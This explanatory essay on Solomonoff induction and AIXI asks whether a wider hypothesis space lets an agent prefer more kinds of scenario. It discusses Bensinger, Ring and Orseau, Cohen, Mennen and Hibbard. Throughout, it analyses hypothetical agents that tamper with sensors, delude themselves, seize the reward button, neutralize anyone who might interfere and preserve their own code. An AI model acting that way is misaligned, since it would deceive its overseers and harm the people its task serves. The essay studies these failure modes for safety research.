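# Can a Solomonoff-style agent with a wider hypothesis space prefer a broader range of scenarios, and does that make it safer?

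## What is a Solomonoff-style agent, and why might a wider hypothesis space make it safer?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It considers every computer program that could have produced a sequence of data and predicts what those programs would output next, giving shorter programs more weight. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined the method with a rule for choosing actions and called the resulting agent AIXI. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a model of what an agent with unlimited computing power would believe and do. A Solomonoff-style agent is any agent that assigns a prior probability to each of a very large set of possible worlds, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as data come in, and chooses actions by their expected utility.

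That stock of possible worlds is the agent's hypothesis space, which contains every world the agent initially gives a non-zero probability. Evidence can never make the agent believe in a world outside this space, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero. In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Rob Bensinger argued that AIXI's space has serious gaps, that an agent with a wider space could also want a wider range of things, and that this would make the agent safer. His argument depends on the details of the prediction method and the decision rule.

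### Predicting with every program at once

In a made-up example, a predictor has seen the six symbols 010101, and only three programs start their output that way. The shortest is 5 bits long and prints 01 forever. An 8-bit program prints 01 three times and then only 1s. A 12-bit program prints 01 three times, adds a single 1, and then runs forever without printing anything else. Solomonoff's prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit, so the three start with weights of $2^{-5}$, $2^{-8}$ and $2^{-12}$, or 128, 16 and 1 parts in 4,096.

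| Program | Length | Prior weight | Share of belief after 010101 | Share after a further 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 forever | 5 bits | 128/4096 | 128/145 (88.3%) | 0 |
| 01 three times, then 1s | 8 bits | 16/4096 | 16/145 (11.0%) | 16/17 (94.1%) |
| 01 three times, one 1, then silence | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1/145 (0.7%) | 1/17 (5.9%) |

All three programs fit the data so far, so only their lengths determine their relative weights. The predictor assigns a probability of about 88% to a 0 and 12% to a 1. If the next bit is a 1, the 5-bit program is ruled out permanently. The other two keep their 16 to 1 ratio, because Bayes' rule scales both up by the same factor so that their probabilities sum to 1. Solomonoff induction does this with infinitely many programs.

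Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the halving from a starting point that does not favor simplicity. Every string of exactly $\ell$ bits gets the same probability, $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is a fixed maximum program length. An $n$-bit program can be followed by any filler, so $2^{\ell-n}$ of these strings begin with it, and their total probability is $2^{\ell-n} \times 2^{-\ell} = 2^{-n}$. Shorter programs get more probability because more of the strings begin with them.

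Coin flips give an equivalent picture. Feed random flips to a universal machine $U$, a computer that can run any program. The chance that the flips spell out a given $n$-bit program is again $2^{-n}$, and the universal probability of a string $x$ is the chance that the machine's output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

Here $p$ ranges over the minimal programs whose output begins with $x$. A program is minimal if it would no longer produce $x$ without its final bits. These programs are deterministic, but the sum also covers worlds that involve chance, because a random process is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore write the same predictor, up to a constant factor, as a mixture over probabilistic hypotheses $\nu$, each weighted by $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that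 computes $\nu$.

The choice of $U$ remains unresolved. Program lengths depend on the programming language, and Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that for any one sequence, the probabilities under two universal machines can differ by any factor.

### Probability that goes missing

After the seventh symbol of the example, the 12-bit program goes silent. It still holds 1/17 of the belief, but it contributes nothing to a 0 and nothing to a 1. So the predictor gives 16/17 to a 1, zero to a 0, and the last 1/17 goes nowhere. In ordinary probability theory this cannot happen: the probability of a string equals the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions. A semimeasure only has to satisfy the inequality

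$$\nu(x) \;\ge\; \sum_{a} \nu(xa)$$

where $a$ runs over the possible next symbols. The shortfall, $L_\nu(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_a \nu(xa)$, is the semimeasure loss at $x$. For $x = 0101011$ in the example it is 17/4096 − 16/4096 = 1/4096, exactly the prior weight of the program that fell silent.

Programs that stop printing can't be excluded in advance, because no algorithm can tell in general which programs will keep printing, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Sterkenburg gives another reason to keep them. If the space held only computable probability measures with no leaks, a mixture over all of them could not itself be computable. This is because, for any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence that it never learns by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less.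 If the space also includes semimeasures, and requires only that a program can approach their values from below, then the mixture is itself a member of the space.

Theorists disagree about what the lost probability means. Some read it as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter consider ignorance an equally natural reading, and they know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. Sterkenburg considers semimeasures mainly a formal necessity and attempts to interpret them secondary.

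### Dominance and the bound on errors

A predictor $M$ dominates a hypothesis $\nu$ if there is some constant $c > 0$ with $M(x) \ge c\,\nu(x)$ for every string $x$. This means that $M$ always gives at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $\nu$ gives. Any Bayesian mixture dominates each of its members, with the member's prior weight $w_\nu$ as the constant, because the mixture is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is $w_\nu\,\nu(x)$.

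A limit on total error follows in two lines. Let the loss at each step be $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that actually came. The step probabilities multiply, so the losses add, and the total loss on $x$ is $-\log_2 M(x)$. Subtracting the loss that $\nu$ would have had on the same data, dominance gives

$$-\log_2 M(x) + \log_2 \nu(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 w_\nu$$

With $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, the right-hand side is $K(\nu)$ bits, regardless of the length of $x$. So the predictor's disadvantage against someone who knew $\nu$ from the start never exceeds $K(\nu)$ bits.

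If the 8-bit program in the example is the true one, the agent's total loss is at most 8 bits. It loses $\log_2(4096/145)$, about 4.82 bits, on the first six symbols and $\log_2(145/17)$, about 3.09 bits, on the surprising 1. That leaves at most about 0.09 bits of loss for all later symbols.

The bound also has a version in terms of plain probabilities, because $1-p$ is never larger than $-\ln p$. For a deterministic sequence, Rathmanner and Hutter give it as

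$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr) \;\le\; K \ln 2$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$ and $K$ is the complexity of the sequence. For a complexity of 8 bits the right-hand side is about 5.5. An infinite sum of such terms can stay finite only if the terms shrink to zero, so the predictions converge on the truth. For a world $\mu$ with chance in it, the expected squared gaps between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones add up to less than $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant.

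The bound on total errors is more reassuring in some worlds than in others. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a sequence that repeats one picture over and over, where the picture takes about a million bits to specify. The total bound then allows about a million errors. A separate bound on future errors is more useful, because it falls to almost zero once the picture has appeared once. Hutter showed in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that no predictor can beat the total bound in general. If there are $2^n$ deterministic worlds, one for each string of $n$ bits, then for any deterministic predictor, one of these worlds produces the opposite of the predicted symbol at every step. The predictor makes $n$ errors in that world, which is $\log_2$ of the number of worlds.

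All of these results need the true world to have a non-zero prior weight. If $w_\nu$ is zero, $-\log_2 w_\nu$ is infinite and there is no finite bound. Sterkenburg argues that the predictor's provable reliability comes from dominance, and that it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds. If he is right, leaving the true world out of a Solomonoff-style predictor's hypothesis space is a more serious problem than choosing awkward weights.

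### AIXI's decision rule

A predictor only watches. To turn it into an agent, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, combined Solomonoff's prior with sequential decision theory, the standard account of how to act over many steps when the odds are known. Agent and environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ (a camera image, say) and a reward $r_k$ (a number). For a chess player the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

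$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The symbol $q$ stands for a program that might be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The universal machine $U$ runs $q$ on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ and prints percepts. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would output exactly those percepts in response to those actions, including the percepts already received. AIXI learns only by excluding from this sum the programs that fail to reproduce the past percepts.

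The square bracket contains the rewards from the present cycle $k$ to the final cycle $m$, the end of the lifetime the designer sets for the agent in advance. Each $\sum$ over a pair $o\,r$ averages over the percepts the agent might receive at that point. Each $\max$ picks the best action at that point, and the $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action itself instead of its value. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent sees percept $k$ before it chooses action $k+1$.

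With one cycle left, the rule reduces to a weighted sum. Suppose two environments remain, one of 5 bits and one of 8, with relative weights of 128 and 16. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 in the 5-bit environment and nothing in the 8-bit one. Pressing the right button gives nothing in the 5-bit environment and 10 in the 8-bit one. Left scores 128 × 1 = 128 and right scores 16 × 10 = 160, so AIXI presses the right button even though the odds are 8 to 1 that it will get nothing. Dividing the scores by the total weight of 144 gives expected rewards of 0.89 and 1.11. An unlikely environment can determine the choice if its reward is large enough, so adding environments to the hypothesis space can change what the agent does even when it considers them very unlikely.

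The bracket also makes AIXI prefer a larger sum of rewards to a smaller one. AIXI is indifferent between two futures with the same total, whatever else happens in them. An agent's range of preferences is the set of pairs of scenarios that its utility function can rank differently. For AIXI, that set includes only pairs whose rewards differ.

### The boundary between agent and world

AIXI is called a Cartesian agent, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because the world it models does not include its own computation. It interacts with that world only by receiving percepts and taking actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them.

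The line is visible in the formula. The programs $q$ take the actions as inputs and never produce them, so no hypothesis explains where the actions come from. The formula takes a $\max$ over every later action, which amounts to assuming that in each future cycle the agent will still be computing its best move from an intact memory. It also treats the percepts as identical to the program's output. Bensinger calls this a bridge axiom, a rigid rule that identifies the agent's experiences with symbols on a program's output tape. He wants to replace it with bridge hypotheses, which are revisable guesses about which physical events are the agent's own perceptions and computations.

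AIXI's hypothesis space is also too small to include a world that contains an AIXI. It includes only worlds whose probabilities a program can at least approach from below, and AIXI is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the environment contains another AIXI, any guarantee that assumes the true world is in the hypothesis space no longer applies.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts such a "dualistic" agent with an embedded one. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as its surroundings. Any agent that people build will be embedded, including any computable approximation of AIXI.

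Bensinger names three symptoms of the Cartesian design, which he had set out in an earlier post. The first is immortalism. AIXI has no hypothesis in which it dies, so it has no reason of its own to avoid a falling anvil. The second is preference solipsism, which means its final preferences are all about its own inputs. The third is a failure to improve itself, because an agent that does not see its reasoning as running on hardware cannot work out how new hardware would affect that reasoning.

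### The claim of 2014

Most of *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Rob and Xia. Rob presents the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-safety researcher who had objected to AIXI as an ideal to build toward, along with some of Bensinger's own. Xia is a fictional character who defends AIXI fairly well.

Xia first proposes giving the agent more data from a scanner that reports the states of its transistors through the sensory channel, so that it eventually learns how its body works. Rob answers that AIXI could predict every reading of the scanner and still be certain that damage to its body will never corrupt its memories, because its hypothesis space doesn't include the possibility that it could. Xia then proposes training AIXI by having a human lower the reward a little whenever it lifts the anvil or nears a cliff, so that it avoids these things without understanding death. Rob replies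 that AIXI would learn what its programmers consider deadly, but not the dangers they fail to notice. Small penalties near the edge of a cliff also wouldn't rule out a large reward at the bottom. And AIXI might connect the penalties with the human hands near the reward button, and test what happens when the hands are gone.

Rob concludes that the very best Cartesian agents might avoid destroying themselves but would not undergo an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement). That makes them implausible candidates for superintelligence, whether friendly or unfriendly. He thinks it would be more useful to start with a "post-Solomonoff" agent that can hypothesize more kinds of scenario. This would also be safer, he says, because "the enlarged hypothesis space means that they can prefer a wider range of scenarios". He regards preference solipsism as a crude and especially dangerous case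 of Cartesian agents' general deficit. An AIXI that has learned enough about the people behind its rewards will find that its best policy is to seize the reward button and neutralize anyone who might interfere.

Bensinger states the link between hypotheses and preferences more definitely in a footnote to the passage, where he writes that an agent with a larger hypothesis space can have a utility function over the states of the world that humans care about. He refers to value learning, a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey in which the agent gradually learns which outcomes are desirable without using the reinforcement framework.

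The worry about reward also appears in work published since the essay. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter grant that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. They extend AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, because they think alignment may require one that a user can specify, but they keep the usual class of hypotheses. Bensinger instead starts with a wider class of hypotheses and expects this to let the agent prefer a broader range of scenarios.

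It isn't obvious what "wider" can mean here, because AIXI's hypothesis space already covers every computable world. Xia objects that a naturalized agent, one that models itself as a physical process, would presumably be computable, so AIXI can think anything it can think. Rob concedes that AIXI's space includes such programs. But AIXI would rely on one only if it had predicted the sensory data better than every rival, and there will always be simpler programs that match its record so far and then predict something unphysical. Rob finds three kinds of scenario missing or distorted: those in which the agent's experience ends, those that contain agents like itself, and those in which its actions and thinking are physical events produced by the world's own laws.

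For the claim to hold, four things have to be true.

1. There is a way to widen the hypothesis space to such scenarios that still leaves the agent with a usable prior and a usable decision rule. Bensinger admits that his own proposal, simple physical worlds plus simple bridge hypotheses, is informal, and Xia is allowed the remark that it may hide worse flaws than AIXI's.
2. Preferences widen along with the space. His word is "can", and it matters whether a larger space merely leaves room for wider preferences or actually brings them about.
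3. The wider preferences stay well defined. Over infinitely many scenarios, a utility function gives guidance only if its expected values exist. The dialogue itself runs into this when Xia suggests an infinite punishment for approaching the cliff, and Rob objects that unbounded utilities combine badly with a prior that gives every program some weight.
4. The agent that results is safer. Bensinger's reason is that it could care about the world instead of a reward channel. It would also acquire the self-knowledge whose absence, on his own account, keeps Cartesian agents from an intelligence explosion, so this last step depends on how the two effects compare.

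## Does adding hypotheses by itself add to what the agent can prefer?

An agent's hypothesis space contains the worlds that might be real, and a separate utility function scores each one. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger expects a larger hypothesis space to let the agent prefer a broader range of scenarios. Whether it does depends on what the utility function takes as input. AIXI's utility function takes only percepts, so it gives the same score to any two worlds that produce the same percepts, however many hypotheses are added.

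### Utility that depends only on percepts

Let $w$ be a possible world, including everything the agent does in it, and let $\text{percepts}(w)$ be the full series of observations and rewards that the agent receives there. AIXI's utility has the form

$$U(w) = u(\text{percepts}(w))$$

where $u$ adds up the rewards. ($U$ stands for utility here, not for the universal machine.) If two worlds have the same percepts, $u$ gets the same input twice and returns the same number twice. Suppose AIXI runs a hospital robot. In one world the patient recovers. In another the patient dies while a faulty monitor goes on showing a healthy pulse, and the robot never finds out. If the percepts match, AIXI ranks the two worlds as equal, and it would still do so after a designer had added a million further worlds.

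The same thing shows up in the expected utility of an action $a$:

$$\sum_w P(w \mid a)\,U(w) \;=\; \sum_e P(e \mid a)\,u(e)$$

On the right, $e$ runs over percept histories, and $P(e \mid a)$ is the combined probability of all the worlds that produce $e$. Individual worlds no longer appear. New hypotheses can change $P(e \mid a)$, and therefore what the agent does, but they don't change $u$.

Adding hypotheses gives the agent more pairs of scenarios to rank, but only in a trivial sense. It ranks a new world with a total reward of 7 above every old world with a total of 5, but it could already rank a 7 above a 5. Solomonoff's prior also already gives every finite percept history some probability, because for each one there is a program that simply prints it. A new hypothesis could give $u$ a new kind of input only by producing something other than an ordinary history, such as a history that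 breaks off when the agent dies, and that case raises separate problems.

Bensinger calls this concern with inputs alone preference solipsism. It limits what the agent wants but not what it believes. AIXI could learn a great deal about the patient, the monitor and the wiring between them, but it would use this knowledge only to predict and control its percepts. Seizing the reward channel is therefore not a mistake by AIXI's own standard, whereas dropping an anvil on itself is, because it would lose future reward. More knowledge could in principle correct a mistake like dropping the anvil, but it only makes AIXI better at seizing the channel.

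### A sensor and a job

A small example shows how the choice of utility function matters when the hypotheses stay fixed. An agent has a job to do, and a sensor reads 1 if the job is done and 0 if it isn't. The agent can work honestly or tamper with the sensor.

| Action | Outcome | Probability | Utility of the sensor reading | Utility of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Job done, sensor reads 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
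| Honest work | Job not done, sensor reads 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Job not done, sensor reads 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | Job not done, sensor reads 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Two agents consider the same outcomes and give them the same probabilities. The first agent's utility is the sensor reading. It expects 0.8 from honest work and 0.95 from tampering, so it tampers. The second agent's utility depends on whether the job is done. It also expects 0.8 from honest work but 0 from tampering, so it works honestly.

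Suppose a wider hypothesis space includes the possibility that tampering sometimes injures a bystander out of the agent's sight. The third row then splits into one world with an injury (probability 0.50) and one without (0.45). The sensor reads 1 in both, so tampering is still worth 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 to the first agent, and the total would be the same however many such worlds the row was split into.

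If the first agent has no hypothesis in which tampering works, it expects a reading of 0 from tampering and does the job honestly. If it instead gives probability $p$ to the hypothesis that tampering works as in the table, and otherwise expects a 0, tampering is worth $0.95p$. This exceeds the 0.8 it expects from honest work when $p$ is above about 0.84. Adding the hypothesis can therefore make the agent's behavior worse from its designer's point of view without changing its preferences.

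### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study tampering in general using an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box, which runs the program on every observation before the agent receives it. The initial program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program, including one that shows the same pleasant picture forever.

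Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan as AIXI does but differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

The reinforcement-learning agent values reward, as AIXI does. Let $P$ be its probability that the world contains a delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. With the box it can give itself the maximum reward of 1, so using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even on the generous assumption that every world without a box pays the full reward. The agent will therefore start using the box no later than when

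$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is about 0.83 for an honest reward of 0.8 and about 0.67 for an honest reward of 0.5. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to raise $P$ as high as needed.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 only once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. It can program the box to show the shortest series of observations that would count as success. If actually reaching the goal takes 10 steps and faking it takes 3, the agent uses the box once the probability $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128, which is less than 1%.

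The prediction-seeking agent gets a point for each observation it predicts correctly. The outside world is complicated and causes errors, so the agent has the box print something simple.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. Its utility for a history $h$ is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the combined prior probability of all the environments that fit $h$, so it gains by ruling environments out. However long it watches a picture it has programmed itself, every environment with a box in it still fits, and $\rho(h)$ can't fall below their combined probability. To lower $\rho(h)$ further, the agent has to look outside the box, so it might try the box but won't keep using it.

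Ring and Orseau argue this for a knowledge-seeker that already knows the true environment, and they expect similar behavior from one that is still learning. They call most of their results "statements" with "arguments" because the results fall short of theorems with proofs. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, does prove that a knowledge-seeker's exploration becomes optimal in the long run for some ways of weighting the future.

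Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. It behaves as designed and does not delude itself, but it is still a preference solipsist because its utility is a function of its own history. Like AIXI, it is indifferent between two worlds that give it the same history. It avoids the box only because inputs it has chosen itself have no value to it. In the hospital, it would examine the monitor carefully, but it would care whether the patient lived only insofar as that affected what it could learn.

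An agent that uses the delusion box also does not simply become idle. Ring and Orseau consider an environment that can read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with the box receives the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations to benefit from the box, which prevents them from seeing threats, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite its reward and still observe the world.

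### Learning a goal from reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that even an ideal learner could never confirm what its designer might hope it would conclude, that reward is a sign that people are pleased with the state of the world. On this argument, the learner could never rule out that people wanted the reward itself to be sent.

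Cohen and Hutter illustrate the problem in an article for The Decoder with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. One hypothesis is that reward follows the box, and another is that it follows the camera. To test these, the agent can hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. It then receives a reward of 1 whatever the box shows, which refutes the first hypothesis. No test could have refuted the second, because every reward arrives through the camera.

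The agent would run the test only if it expected to gain more reward than it would lose by running it. Suppose it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 10%, the box usually shows 0.6, and the time spent fetching the paper loses it 2 units of reward. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent gains 0.4 per step from then on. With 1,000 steps ahead, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40, well above the 2 units lost. The expected gain falls to 0.8 with only 20 steps ahead, so the agent would skip the test.

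Cohen and colleagues make six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward follows the physical signal.
4. A test that separates the two hypotheses costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
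6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent experiments and ends up pursuing the signal. The last two concern whether it could take control of the signal and keep that control when people try to stop it. Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of such an agent.

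The third assumption, about the prior, can fail. Cohen accepts that it may not hold for an agent that has only ever seen chess boards. "The world is a chess board and winning gives reward" is a much shorter hypothesis than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it, and the memory cell where that computer records who won. An agent with an economically useful job usually has to model the Earth anyway, so the signal hypothesis adds few bits. A narrow view of the world prevents tampering in the chess player, as it does in the sensor example.

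Other critics object that training by reward need not produce an agent that aims at reward. A person can predict that a drug would feel better than anything else in their life and still refuse it, because it would change what they care about. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen replies that an agent can do some tasks well only by aiming at reward. An agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty tries at each, must find out what raises the score and then do it, which amounts to optimizing reward on purpose. This supports the claim that a capable agent can optimize reward, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would do so everywhere, including where it has other goals. The objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximizes reward by definition.

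Cohen and colleagues also discuss five possible ways around the problem and their main concerns about each:

- myopia, which makes the agent care only about the near future
- imitation learning, which trains it to copy people
- quantilization, which has it choose at random among fairly good ordinary actions instead of taking the best one
- risk aversion
- inverse reinforcement learning, which has it infer people's goals from their behavior

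In the test with the paper, cutting the horizon from 1,000 steps to 20 has the same effect as myopia would. All five change how the agent plans or what it learns from, and none works by adding hypotheses.

The argument applies to agents that learn their goal from observations. If the designer instead writes the goal directly into the utility function, as a score for states of the world, there is no message about the goal for the agent to intercept.

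### Scoring histories and programs

Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility for the whole history of actions and observations. This solves the sensor example, because the designer can give every history that contains tampering a utility of 0, while honest work scores 0.8. But the designer has to recognize every form of tampering from the agent's commands and percepts alone. Alex Mennen, replying in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects that the utility still depends only on what the agent can see. In the hospital example, a dead patient and a living one still get the same score if the robot has issued the same commands and the monitor shows the same pulse.

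Mennen's own proposal, which he sets out in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, moves one term of Hutter's formula. AIXI's sum of rewards stands outside the sum over programs. That inner sum includes only programs that print exactly the given percepts, so the rewards are the same for all of them, and the bracket can move inside without changing the result. Each program then stands beside its own score. Mennen replaces the score with a utility $u(q, a_{1:m})$ that depends on the program $q$ and the agent's actions:

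$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q\,\in\,Q(a_{1:m},\,o_{1:m})}2^{-\ell(q)}\,u(q,a_{1:m})$$

Here $Q(a_{1:m}, o_{1:m})$ is the set of programs that respond to those actions with those observations. A program and a list of actions together determine everything that happens in the modelled world, so $u$ can depend on any of it, including things the agent never observes. In the sensor example, $u$ would run the program with the action "tamper" and return 0 because the job isn't done in the resulting world.

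Mennen's agent has the same hypothesis space as AIXI, but because its utility function takes a different input, it can rank pairs of worlds that AIXI can't. These preferences therefore don't require the wider hypothesis space that Bensinger wanted.

The drawback is that someone has to write a $u$ that works on every program. A program is an unlabeled string of bits. One program might simulate every atom in the room, another might track only the job and the sensor, and a third might print the right readings from a stored table without representing the job at all. The designer has to define "job done" for all three, and translating a utility from one model to another is itself a hard problem.

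A second difficulty affects agents that, unlike AIXI, care about more than their percepts. Suppose two programs give the same percepts whatever the agent does, but one also simulates people in the next building, which takes 10 more bits. Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one. No evidence can change that ratio, because the two programs always make the same predictions. An agent that cares about the unseen people therefore always has to rely on the prior to judge whether they exist.

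Mennen's agent also keeps the Cartesian boundary, because Mennen treats actions the way AIXI does. The agent could protect the patient and still fail to predict that a blow to its own processor would change its later decisions.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, approaches the same problem in two steps. The agent first picks the single model that best explains its history $h$, weighing fit against prior probability:

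$$\lambda(h) := \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Writing $q_0$ for that model, the agent then averages over the histories $z$ that the model's internal states may have gone through:

$$u(h) := \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\;u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent learns its model. Hibbard proposes writing specifications that the agent later matches to structures in the learned model. A specification might be "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", with an address, photographs and a medical description of health. The utility function can refer to the model directly if the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess. Hibbard concedes that no model-based utility function is possible when the designer knows nothing about the environment, and he considers the physical world an intermediate case.

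The environment in his first example has three true-or-false variables, $r$, $s$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The variable $s$ becomes true if exactly one of $r$ and $v$ was true at the previous step and false otherwise, but this result is flipped with 1% probability. The agent observes $s$ and $v$ but never $r$, and it has a simple delusion box that can overwrite both observations. Its utility is 1 whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed". By the end of a training phase, it has learned how the variables work and identified $r$ as the one to match.

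An agent that keeps watching can always match $r$, because $r$ copies the $s$ that the agent saw one step earlier. An agent that blinds itself can continue the pattern from memory, but it can't see the 1% errors as they accumulate. After 70 blind steps it would be right about 72% of the time, and after several hundred it would do barely better than chance. So the agent doesn't use the delusion box. In Hibbard's second example, the agent must predict a variable that may change at random on one step in four. It can earn an average of 0.875 by watching and 0.5 by deluding itself.

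In both cases the agent observes the world because accurate beliefs help it score well. But Hibbard points out that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world has no further use for observations, so it gains nothing by keeping them accurate. He demonstrates his result with two examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The method also requires a good model. Hibbard responds in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than self-delusion, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

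Choosing a single model can also let an agent raise its expected score without helping to get the job done. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard notes that the utility must be a function of the entire history because the model is. An agent that goes on learning would then score each possible future with whichever model that future's data favored. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to a model in which the job isn't done and 0.4 to one in which it is. It uses the first model, so its score is 0. It could run a test that has no effect on the job but always comes out positive if the job is done, and 4 times in 9 if it isn't. A positive result would raise the probability of "done" to 0.6, making that the favored model and raising the score to 1. Even if the agent predicts the result with the pessimistic model alone, its expected score is 4/9 with the test and 0 without it. Mennen's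 formula avoids this problem because it averages over programs. Its expected score is 0.4 without the test and 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4 with it.

Hibbard's framework also separates the agent from the world. He writes that it leaves out the agent's physical implementation, and that including this in the agent's model would be useful. His proof that the agent won't rewrite its own utility function assumes, among other things, that the environment can't read or write the agent's program.

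New hypotheses are needed at that boundary. Mennen's formula multiplies each score by the weight of its program, and a world outside the hypothesis space has a weight of zero. A designer could write a severe penalty for worlds in which something corrupts the agent's memory and its later choices go wrong. If no program in the space describes such a world, the penalty never affects a decision. A wider hypothesis space is therefore necessary for some preferences but never sufficient, because the designer still has to write a utility function that treats the new worlds differently.

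## Do preferences stay well defined when the hypothesis space grows?

A utility function over states of the world lets an agent care about the patient instead of the monitor, but it can stop giving usable answers as the hypothesis space grows. With three hypotheses, an expected utility is a sum of three numbers and always exists, but with infinitely many, the sum can be infinite or undefined. A new hypothesis may also describe the world in terms that the utility function doesn't use.

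AIXI avoids both problems because its preferences are narrow. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the lifetime is 1,000 cycles, no world can be worth more than 1,000. AIXI's utility function also takes only percepts as input, and every hypothesis produces those. An agent that cares about more than its rewards may face either problem.

### Stakes that grow faster than probabilities shrink

Suppose an agent values the number of people who live good lives, and that under hypothesis $k$ its choice affects $2^k$ people. A program for hypothesis $k$ needs a fixed number of bits plus a code for $k$. One simple code writes each binary digit of $k$ twice and marks the end with 01, which takes at most $2\log_2 k + 4$ bits. Since each bit halves the prior weight, hypothesis $k$ has a weight of at least $c/k^2$, where the constant $c$ depends on the fixed part of the program. Multiplying by the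 utility gives the terms of the expected utility:

| $k$ | Utility $2^k$ | Prior weight, at least | Term in the sum, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | $c/100$ | $10c$ |
| 20 | about 1 million | $c/400$ | $2{,}600c$ |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | $c/900$ | 1.2 million $c$ |

The terms keep growing, so the sum is infinite however small $c$ is. Even if $c$ is one in a trillion, the terms pass 1 at $k = 52$.

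A utility that grows slowly doesn't help either. If the agent values only the logarithm of the number of people, a world with $2^{2^k}$ people has a utility of $2^k$. The program for that world still only has to encode $k$, so the expected utility sum contains the same terms as before. The same construction works for any unbounded computable utility function, because a short program can search for an outcome worth at least $2^k$.

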